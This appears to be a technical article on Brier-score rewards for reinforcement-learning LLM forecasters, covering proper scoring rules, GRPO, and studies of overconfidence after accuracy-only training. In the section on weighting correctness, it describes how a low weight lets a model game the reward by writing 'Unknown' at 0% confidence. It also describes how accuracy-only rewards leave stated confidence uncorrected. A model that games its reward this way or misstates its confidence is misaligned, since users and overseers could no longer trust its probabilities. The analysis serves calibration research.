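# Brier-score rewards for calibrated language-model forecasters, and the tension between accuracy and calibration

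## What is being trained: an answer, a probability and a reward

A language-model forecaster reads a question whose answer isn't yet known and writes a prediction with a probability. Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a scoring program gives each one a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users want predictions that often come true and probabilities they can rely on, but rewarding only one of these can easily make the other worse. Most attempts to reward both start from the Brier score, a measure that Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau proposed in 1950 for forecasts of rain.

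### One question in two forms

In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. A few weeks earlier, someone could have asked a forecaster whether parliament would confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July. The forecaster would answer this yes-or-no question with one number, the probability of Yes. Someone could also have asked an open-ended question about the same vote, "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" The forecaster would then have to come up with a name, without a list of candidates, and state how likely it is to be right.

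The open-ended version comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025). In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, they used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 open-ended questions and trained a forecaster, OpenForecaster, on them. They preferred this form partly because a coin flip gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so training on those questions often rewards bad reasoning. Open-ended questions are harder to grade, since the grader has to decide whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same answer. Chandak and colleagues used a small language model as the grader and found in manual checks that it was at least 95% accurate.

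Both forms need a rule for settling the question, a date, and a limit on what the forecaster may know. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task so that the forecaster may use only information available before the moment of decision. A model that has already seen the outcome, in its training text or on a web page updated after that moment, is recalling the answer rather than forecasting it.

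The correctness indicator c is 1 if the model's answer matches the outcome and 0 if it does not. The reported confidence q is the probability the model gives that its answer is right. The success probability p is the actual chance that the answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, we can treat "Yes" as the answer, so q is the reported probability of Yes and c is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

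*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has named an answer, that answer is either right or wrong. The uncertainty lies in the predictor, which has limited information or computing time. One can read p as the share of answers that turn out right among all those the model gives on evidence of this quality.

The main difference between the two forms is that the model's answer affects p only on open-ended questions. There, p depends on which name the model writes, so a better candidate raises it and an implausible one lowers it to zero. On a yes-or-no question, p is fixed regardless of what the model writes, and the model can only report it more or less accurately.

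### Accuracy without calibration, and the reverse

Accuracy is the share of questions on which c = 1. A yes-or-no forecast gives only a probability, so evaluators usually derive the answer from it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), for instance, counts a forecast of 50% or more as Yes and anything lower as No.

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often its answers are right. If it assigns a probability of 30% to each of a thousand answers and about 300 of them are right, it is calibrated at 30%.

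Neither accuracy nor calibration implies the other. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 open-ended questions. Forecaster A gets 30 right and writes "30%" every time, so A is perfectly calibrated but wrong on most questions. Forecaster B gets 70 right and writes "99%" every time. B is more than twice as accurate, but anyone who bets at the odds implied by 99% will lose money, because B is wrong 30 times in 100 instead of once. Accuracy doesn't reveal this overconfidence because it is calculated without q.

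### The Brier score

The Brier score for a single forecast is (q − c)², the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome c. The score for many forecasts is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who writes 50% every time gets 0.25. A scores 0.21 on the hundred questions and B scores 0.294, so A has the better score despite being less accurate.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score intended to encourage honest forecasts. Under the verification schemes of the time, forecasters could do better by "hedging" than by stating their honest opinion, and they often found the scoring scheme easier to study than the weather. In Brier's example of ten real forecasts, rain fell on three occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Brier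 added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the score, so the two figures are 0.095 and 0.21 on today's scale.

Why the score leaves no room for hedging takes three lines to show. The answer is right with probability p, which costs (1 − q)², and wrong with probability 1 − p, which costs q². The expected loss is therefore

E[(q − c)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

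Only the first term of the last line contains q, and it is zero when q = p. Any other report raises the expected loss by the square of the difference between q and p. If p is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 30%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.57 for 90%.

The second term, p(1 − p), is the loss that remains when the forecaster reports p exactly. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero at both ends. This is harmless on a yes-or-no question, where the forecaster can't affect p, but it matters on an open-ended question, where p depends on which answer the forecaster gives. A calibrated forecaster who is right 30% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time both have an expected loss of 0.21, while a model that deliberately names an impossible candidate and writes 0% gets the best possible loss, zero. These rewards therefore add a separate credit for being right, with a weight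 w that the designer has to choose.

Papers sometimes use "Brier score" to mean different quantities, so comparing their scores requires checking the formulas. Chandak and colleagues, for example, use the name for a score that runs from −1 to 1, where higher is better and a correct answer earns up to one point.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a scoring rule, a function that takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) calls a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. It writes scores as rewards to maximise, while much of the newer literature writes them as penalties to minimise, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare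 and Ziegel, 2025) explains. Reversing the sign of a penalty gives the reward needed for training.

The rule needs to be strictly proper because under a rule that is only proper, other reports can have the same expected score as the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery give the zero-one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It awards one point if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs. On a yes-or-no question where p is 0.7, reports of 51%, 70% and 99% all get the best expected score, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose 70% over the other two.

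Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if a forecaster's reward is the probability it placed on whatever happened, it can raise its average reward by exaggerating. When p is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.70.

The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. In practice, it differs from the Brier score mainly by penalizing confident errors much more heavily. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalized 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite.

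The Brier and logarithmic scores both give the true probability the best expected score, but they can rank forecasters who miss it differently. Suppose two forecasters are each right nine times in ten, and one always writes 99% while the other always writes 70%. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130, where lower is better), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.47, again where lower is better). Waghmare and Ziegel observe that such differences in ranking persist even with unlimited data, so an evaluator has to pick the rule to suit the application. Every model in training is an imperfect forecaster, so the choice of rule affects what it learns along the way.

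### Taking a Brier score apart

A single Brier score mixes several things together. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, credit Murphy (1973) with the classical way of separating them. Sort the forecasts into groups that state the same probability. Let qₖ be the probability stated in group k, aₖ the share of that group that proved right, fₖ the group's share of all forecasts, and a the overall share that proved right. Then

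Brier score = Σ fₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² − Σ fₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum, reliability, is the calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second sum, resolution, measures how much the groups' results differ. It is subtracted, so more resolution lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall rate.

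B's Brier score of 0.294 consists of 0.084 for reliability, zero for resolution and 0.21 for uncertainty. Forecaster C also gets 70 of the 100 questions right but can tell the easy ones from the hard ones. C writes 90% on sixty questions and gets 54 right, and writes 40% on the other forty and gets 16 right. C's reliability term is zero and its resolution is 0.06, so its Brier score is 0.15. Brier recognized the need for resolution in 1950, warning that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not make forecasts useful, and that useful ones tend to lie near the extremes. Gneiting and Raftery state the aim as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are.

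In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends only on the weather. It is likewise fixed for a given set of yes-or-no questions, which makes it a useful baseline. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the questions resolved to Yes, so a forecaster that always gave 28.5% would score 0.204, and a model that scored 0.19 would have learned rather little beyond the base rate. A market price can serve as a harder baseline. The GRPO-trained forecaster in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* scored 0.160 on a set of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the market's own probabilities scored about 0.134. For open-ended questions, the overall rate a is the model's own accuracy, so the uncertainty term changes as training changes the answers. A Brier score may then fall because the model's accuracy has dropped from 50% to 30%.

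Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both use ten bins. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no questions, the comparison is between events that happened and events that did not.

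| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always writes 30% | 30% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: always writes 99% | 70% | 0.294 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| C: writes 90% or 40% | 70% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.79 |

A perfect ECE like A's guarantees little by itself, because any forecaster that knows its average accuracy can get one by reporting that figure as its confidence in every answer. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers, so it can miss poor calibration. If C lowered every confidence by thirty percentage points, to 60% and 10%, the ranking would not change and its AUROC would stay at 0.79, but its ECE would rise to 0.30 and its Brier score to 0.24.

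### One step of GRPO

The training method for these forecasters comes from mathematics and programming, where models are usually trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's final answer against a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, so the reward is just c. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses this reward. In forecasting, the known solution is the outcome of the event, which is available once the event has happened.

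The common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. This saves considerable memory, but as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt to make the comparison informative.

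Each training step begins with a prompt that contains the question, perhaps some news articles from before the cutoff, and an instruction to finish with a probability (and an answer, if the question is open-ended). The model then writes a group of responses, which differ because sampling is random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, while Chandak and colleagues used eight, as did Turtel and colleagues.

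Next, the scoring program extracts the probability q from each response and computes the reward. For example, the yes-or-no question about Svyrydenko might have a group of only four responses, with the negative Brier score as the reward. Parliament confirmed Svyrydenko, so c = 1 and each reward is −(q − 1)². The average reward in the group is −0.30. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the advantage, which is positive for responses that scored above average and negative for those that scored below it.

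| Stated probability of Yes | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.34 | −1.50 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.62 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +1.14 |

The original algorithm then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.227. This puts every group on the same scale, however much its rewards vary. Chandak et al. and Turtel et al. leave out this step, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces serious overconfidence to it.

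Finally, the algorithm updates the model by raising the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and lowering it in the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* limits these changes with a clip, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so the reasoning, the candidate's name and the digits of the stated probability become more or less likely together, even if only one of them was wrong.

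If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Under RLVR this happens whenever a question is so hard that every response in the group is wrong.

The step in the table favours 80% over 60% only because the event happened, and would do so even if 60% had been the better forecast on the evidence available in June. If parliament had chosen somebody else, the step would have favoured 20%. These pushes balance only over many questions, and they balance at q = p if the reward is strictly proper and the advantages are undistorted.

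## What rewarding accuracy alone does to a model's confidence

Language models trained only to get answers right usually state too much confidence in their wrong answers. Three mechanisms contribute. The first affects the probability q that the model writes, the second affects its choice between answering and saying it doesn't know, and the third affects the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its response. These mechanisms are easy to mix up because researchers use "confidence" both for a number the model writes and for a number they compute from its token probabilities.

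### Nothing corrects the written number

The accuracy-only reward is R = c. Its expected value is p whatever confidence the model reports, so if p is 0.3, reports of 30% and 99% both earn 0.3 on average. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, the reward is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report maximizes the expected reward but so does an exaggerated one.

The same holds inside a GRPO step. A model normally writes its confidence after its answer, when c is already fixed. After the same answer, "30%" and "99%" get the same advantage, so the expected update favours neither. The written confidence can still drift because it depends on the same weights as the reasoning, and the reward doesn't bring it back towards p. In some accuracy-only runs, the model never writes a confidence during training, and evaluators ask for one only afterwards.

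This explains why overconfidence survives training. It doesn't predict that overconfidence will grow, and the experiments have found changes in both directions.

### Guessing is free

Under R = c, a wrong answer earns zero and so does "I don't know". A guess with a 2% chance of being right is worth 0.02, which is better than nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common training objectives encourage guessing in this way. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, work out when a model should answer if errors do carry a cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering is then worth

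p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

which is positive only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing never loses.

This incentive affects whether the model answers, but not its stated confidence, q. A model could guess at every question and still be perfectly calibrated by giving its worst guesses a low confidence, such as 2%. Guessing leads to confident errors only if the stated confidence also goes uncorrected. Damani and colleagues give an example in which three versions of a model had to name the 2018 winner of the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. All three named the wrong person. The model trained only for accuracy gave its answer 100% confidence, while a model whose reward included a Brier penalty gave its answer 25%.

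A model rewarded only for accuracy can still abstain, despite the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, He and colleagues' accuracy-only model got only 5.2% right when it had to answer everything. They also scored it with abstention allowed, averaging over penalties that correspond to thresholds from 0 to 90%. Answering every question at that accuracy would have scored about −0.40, but the model scored −0.21, so it must have abstained on a good share of the questions. A likely reason is that the model learns nothing from groups in which every response earns zero, so training does not discourage abstaining on questions it can never answer.

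### Concentration raises token probabilities

Researchers can also measure confidence without asking the model for a number, by computing the probability it assigned to the text it generated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) defines this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A thousand tokens at 99% each would give a product of about 0.00004, but the paper's reported values are often well above 0.5, so they presumably come from some kind of per-token average.

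Ma and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that accuracy-only training drives this quantity up. For a given question, the expected reward is the total probability the model places on right responses, so an optimal policy places none on wrong ones. They conclude that, without a term rewarding variety, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single right response. The proof in their appendix shows only that such a policy is one optimum among many, since a policy that spreads its probability evenly over four right responses earns the same reward.

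There is still a reason to expect probability to concentrate on fewer responses in practice. Suppose a simplified policy has one adjustable score (a logit) for each complete response. A gradient step on expected accuracy changes each score in proportion to π(c − a), where π is the response's current probability, c is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a is the policy's accuracy on the question. If two right responses have probabilities of 30% and 10% and the rest are wrong, a is 0.4. The first score rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the second in proportion to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the more common right response becomes more likely relative to the other at each step.

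High token probabilities are harmless on questions the model always gets right but can be a problem on unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues point out that a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, whereas a small change in the question can change whether an answer is correct. A model that has learned to assign high probability to one response may therefore assign equally high probability to a wrong one.

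To measure the effect, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with accuracy-only GRPO and tracked it on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. During training, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They also report that overconfidence error, which counts calibration gaps only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

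The description of the confidence curve doesn't specify whether the curve shows written or token-based confidence, and the curve is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On AIME 2024, the trained model had an accuracy of 42.5% and a token-based ECE of 0.370, so its mean token-based confidence was at most 0.80. The same calculation gives at most 0.92 for written confidence.

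The overconfidence figures match the paper's averages for token-based confidence over five benchmarks, although its text attributes them to AIME 2024. In those averages, ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the paper's formula, overconfidence error is part of ECE and can't exceed it, so 0.362 must come from some other calculation. The AUROC of token-based confidence fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.749. Together, the measurements suggest that the model became more confident in its text, but they are weak evidence of how much worse its calibration became.

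Similar concerns predate RLVR and, before 2025, centred on preference training, in which a model learns from human judgments of its responses. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) for the point that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. They also cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that preference-trained models were better calibrated in the confidence they wrote than in their token probabilities. That work involved a different reward, so it is mainly of historical interest here, but it shows that a model's written confidence can differ from its token probabilities.

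### The RLCR experiment

Damani and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of written confidence with and without a calibration reward. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with R = c and, separately, with R = c − (q − c)². The second is the free-form Brier reward, which they call RLCR. In theory, it favours both the most likely answer and an honest q.

In one set of training runs, Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and gave the model eight paragraphs per question. Both key paragraphs were present in a third of the 20,000 training questions, one was missing in another third, and both were missing in the rest, with irrelevant paragraphs bringing the total to eight. This meant the model could learn to notice missing evidence. The main test was easier, because all 1,000 questions included both key paragraphs. Another set of runs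 used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Training used GRPO with 32 responses per prompt and no standard-deviation normalisation, so the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec traced to that step can't account for the results.

The accuracy-only model wrote only its reasoning and an answer during training. At test time, the researchers obtained q by appending an unfinished sentence about its confidence, which the model completed with a number from 0 to 100. The RLCR model was trained to write an analysis of its uncertainty and then a probability.

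Damani and colleagues also tried to get better confidence estimates from the accuracy-only model's responses. They trained two classifiers, each another copy of the 7B model, to predict from a question and response whether the answer was right. One minimized cross-entropy (the logarithmic score) and the other the Brier score. A linear probe, which needs less compute, made the same prediction from the model's final-layer activations. The fourth method used the average probability of the tokens in the answer itself as the confidence. All four methods leave the accuracy-only model's answers unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

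The next table gives results for the models trained on HotpotQA. The right-hand columns show averages over six datasets not used in training: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual recall), CommonsenseQA, GPQA (graduate-level science), and MATH-500 and GSM8K (mathematics).

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
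| Base model, written | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy-only, written | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
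| Answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, written | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the accuracy-only row, the Brier score and ECE both equal the model's error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. This is what would happen if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. An AUROC of 0.50 also fits a model that states practically the same confidence every time.

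The base model was already badly overconfident. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives an average stated confidence of about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. Accuracy-only training raised that average by about seven percentage points. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the gap widened and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

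Whether accuracy-only training "damages calibration" therefore depends on the measure and the test. ECE improved on the training task and worsened elsewhere. AUROC fell in both cases, but it started at 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so the base model's written confidence already barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

Part of the deterioration on other datasets may also come from how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The base model's prompt asked it to consider its confidence before answering, whereas the accuracy-only model only completed a sentence at the end. When Damani and colleagues gave the accuracy-only model the analysis prompt used for RLCR, its ECE on the other datasets fell to 0.39, about the same as the base model's, but on HotpotQA it fell only to 0.34. Even without the analysis, the RLCR model, which was trained with a different reward, had much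 lower ECEs of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets.

The classifiers show that the accuracy-only model's responses still contained evidence about which answers were right, though its written confidence did not reflect it. Answer-token probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, at 0.72, but its values were far too high. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1.

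Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA comes from lowering overall confidence. Assigning 63% confidence to every answer from the accuracy-only model would give a score of 0.233, compared with 0.37 for the model itself and 0.21 for RLCR. The remaining improvement of about 0.02 comes from RLCR's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. That ability showed more clearly when the test questions also had paragraphs missing. RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08, while the accuracy-only model's AUROC stayed at 0.50 and its ECE was 0.54.

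A single corrected figure would not work across the other datasets, where accuracy ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to about 91% on CommonsenseQA. Results on some datasets also reverse the average. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy-only model had the lower ECE, 0.09 against 0.30 for RLCR, because its stated confidence of nearly 100% was close to its actual accuracy, while RLCR was underconfident. RLCR's confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers better there, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

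In the mathematics runs, the results were similar for accuracy-only training and less favourable for RLCR. The "other datasets" here are five datasets not used in training, including HotpotQA.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, written | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy-only, written | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
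| Cross-entropy classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Brier classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 52.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Answer-token probability | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| RLCR, written | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

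On mathematics, the classifiers ranked answers clearly better than plain RLCR but required running a second 7B model. RLCR matched them only after a warm-up that trained the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. That version lost accuracy on other subjects, where it often found the right answer in its reasoning but put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

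Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that removes the incentive to guess when unsure. It gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an explicit abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward only when p exceeded one half. They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the other datasets, compared with 0.37 and 0.46 for the accuracy-only model. Most of the overconfidence remained without the incentive to guess, as one would expect if the main problem is that the reward ignores q.

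When the RLCR model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. But on unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question still often added up to more than 100%, which is inconsistent.

### Results on other models

ECE on unfamiliar datasets does not always increase. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on two other models, it barely changed. Contrary to the usual account, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that after accuracy-only GRPO, written confidence improved on every measure they used. The table shows written confidence before and after accuracy-only training.

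| Study | Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| | OLMo-2-7B, other datasets | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% → 62.7% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| | Qwen3-8B, other datasets | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
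| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| | Qwen3-8B, code | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.690 → 0.753 |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained on code, tested on mathematics | 43.9% → 56.4% | 0.472 → 0.335 | 0.644 → 0.734 |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics, tested on code | 45.5% → 49.5% | 0.418 → 0.315 | 0.690 → 0.721 |

The large drop in ECE that Fan and colleagues found on mathematics came mostly from the model being right far more often, rather than from a change in its stated confidence. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average stated confidence of roughly 91% both before and after training.

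That explanation can't account for the rise in AUROC, which reflects better ranking. The result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 across three random seeds for both mathematics and code. But Fan and colleagues also saw AUROC rise in single runs on smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.691 to 0.782 at 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.641 to 0.813 at 4 billion.

Ma and colleagues trained the same 8B model on problems from the same DeepScaleR collection, but saw the AUROC of written confidence fall. The prompts may account for some of the difference. Fan and colleagues asked the model to identify specific steps that could be wrong before giving a number, while Ma and colleagues asked only for the number. Ma and colleagues also trained their accuracy-only model on prompts that did not mention confidence, and capped responses at 3,000 tokens, compared with 8,192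 in Fan and colleagues' study. Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

Measured confidence also depends on how evaluators read it. A model that writes "0.9" has sampled those digits from a distribution of possible values, and Fan and colleagues also computed the average of that distribution. For their mathematics model trained only for accuracy, using the average raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, so the model had more information about its likely errors than its written numbers conveyed. It was still overconfident, and ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192.

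## Choosing how much weight to give a right answer

The accuracy-only reward leaves the stated confidence uncorrected, while the Brier penalty alone gives no credit for a good answer. Adding the two, with a weight w on correctness, gives a family of rewards:

R = w·c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns w − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If w is 1 and the model states 80% (q = 0.8), it gets 0.96 for being right and −0.64 for being wrong.

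The weight makes no difference on yes-or-no questions, because c depends only on whether the event happened, so every response to the question gets the same w·c. Chandak and colleagues therefore added the extra credit for correctness only on open-ended questions, where the weight determines whether a better candidate earns more than a worse one.

### What an honest report earns

The expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

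E[R] = wp − (q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the middle term contains q, and it is zero at q = p. The best report is therefore the true probability, whatever the weight. A model that reports it earns

V(p) = wp − p(1 − p) = (w − 1)p + p².

The table shows V(p) for four weights.

| Weight | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0 | −0.0475 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0 |
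| w = 0.5 | 0 | −0.0225 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| w = 1 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| w = 2 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 2 |

The p = 0 column matters most, because a model can get that result on any question by writing an answer that can't be right, such as "Unknown", and giving it 0% confidence.

With w = 0, nothing beats this. Even a surely right answer at 100% only equals it.

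With w = 0.5, V(p) equals p(p − 0.5), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. Since V(0) = 0, a surely wrong answer scores higher than any honest attempt with less than an even chance of being right. More generally, for weights below 1, a surely wrong answer scores higher than an honest attempt whenever p is between 0 and 1 − w.

V(p) is lowest at half that value, (1 − w)/2, which is 0.25 when w is 0.5. For that w, when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, a slightly better answer earns slightly more, but answering "Unknown" earns more still. GRPO compares whole responses, and a group may well contain both a serious attempt and an "Unknown", so the higher threshold, 1 − w, matters more.

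The slope of V(p) is w − 1 + 2p. When w ≥ 1, this is never negative, so choosing an answer that is more likely to be right always raises V(p). At w = 1, however, the gain is tiny for answers that are unlikely to be right.

### The same reward under different names

The free-form Brier reward with w = 1 is c − (q − c)². Chandak and colleagues call this reward "only Brier score", while Damani and colleagues describe it as correctness plus Brier.

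The difference comes from how Chandak and colleagues derive their score. They start from the Brier score for questions with many possible answers, which sums the squared errors for all the candidates. Their forecaster names one candidate with probability q, and they assume it gives the others zero. If the named candidate is right, the sum is (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the sum is q² + 1, where q² comes from the named candidate and 1 from the true answer, which got no probability. Negating each sum and adding 1 gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

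Their "Brier score" thus already rewards correctness, because it penalizes missing the true answer. They acknowledge that assuming zero probability for every unnamed answer isn't strictly correct, since a forecaster who gives one name 40% presumably has other names in mind for the remaining 60%.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a third notation. Its Brier-k reward, c − k(q − c)², puts the weight on the penalty instead of on the right answer. Dividing it by k gives the family above with w = 1/k. Rescaling doesn't change which behaviour gets the highest reward, but it does change the size of the training signal.

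| Reward | Weight | Damani and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | no Brier penalty | RLVR | Only accuracy | Correctness-only |
| −(q − c)² | w = 0 | Brier term alone | (no name) | Brier Score |
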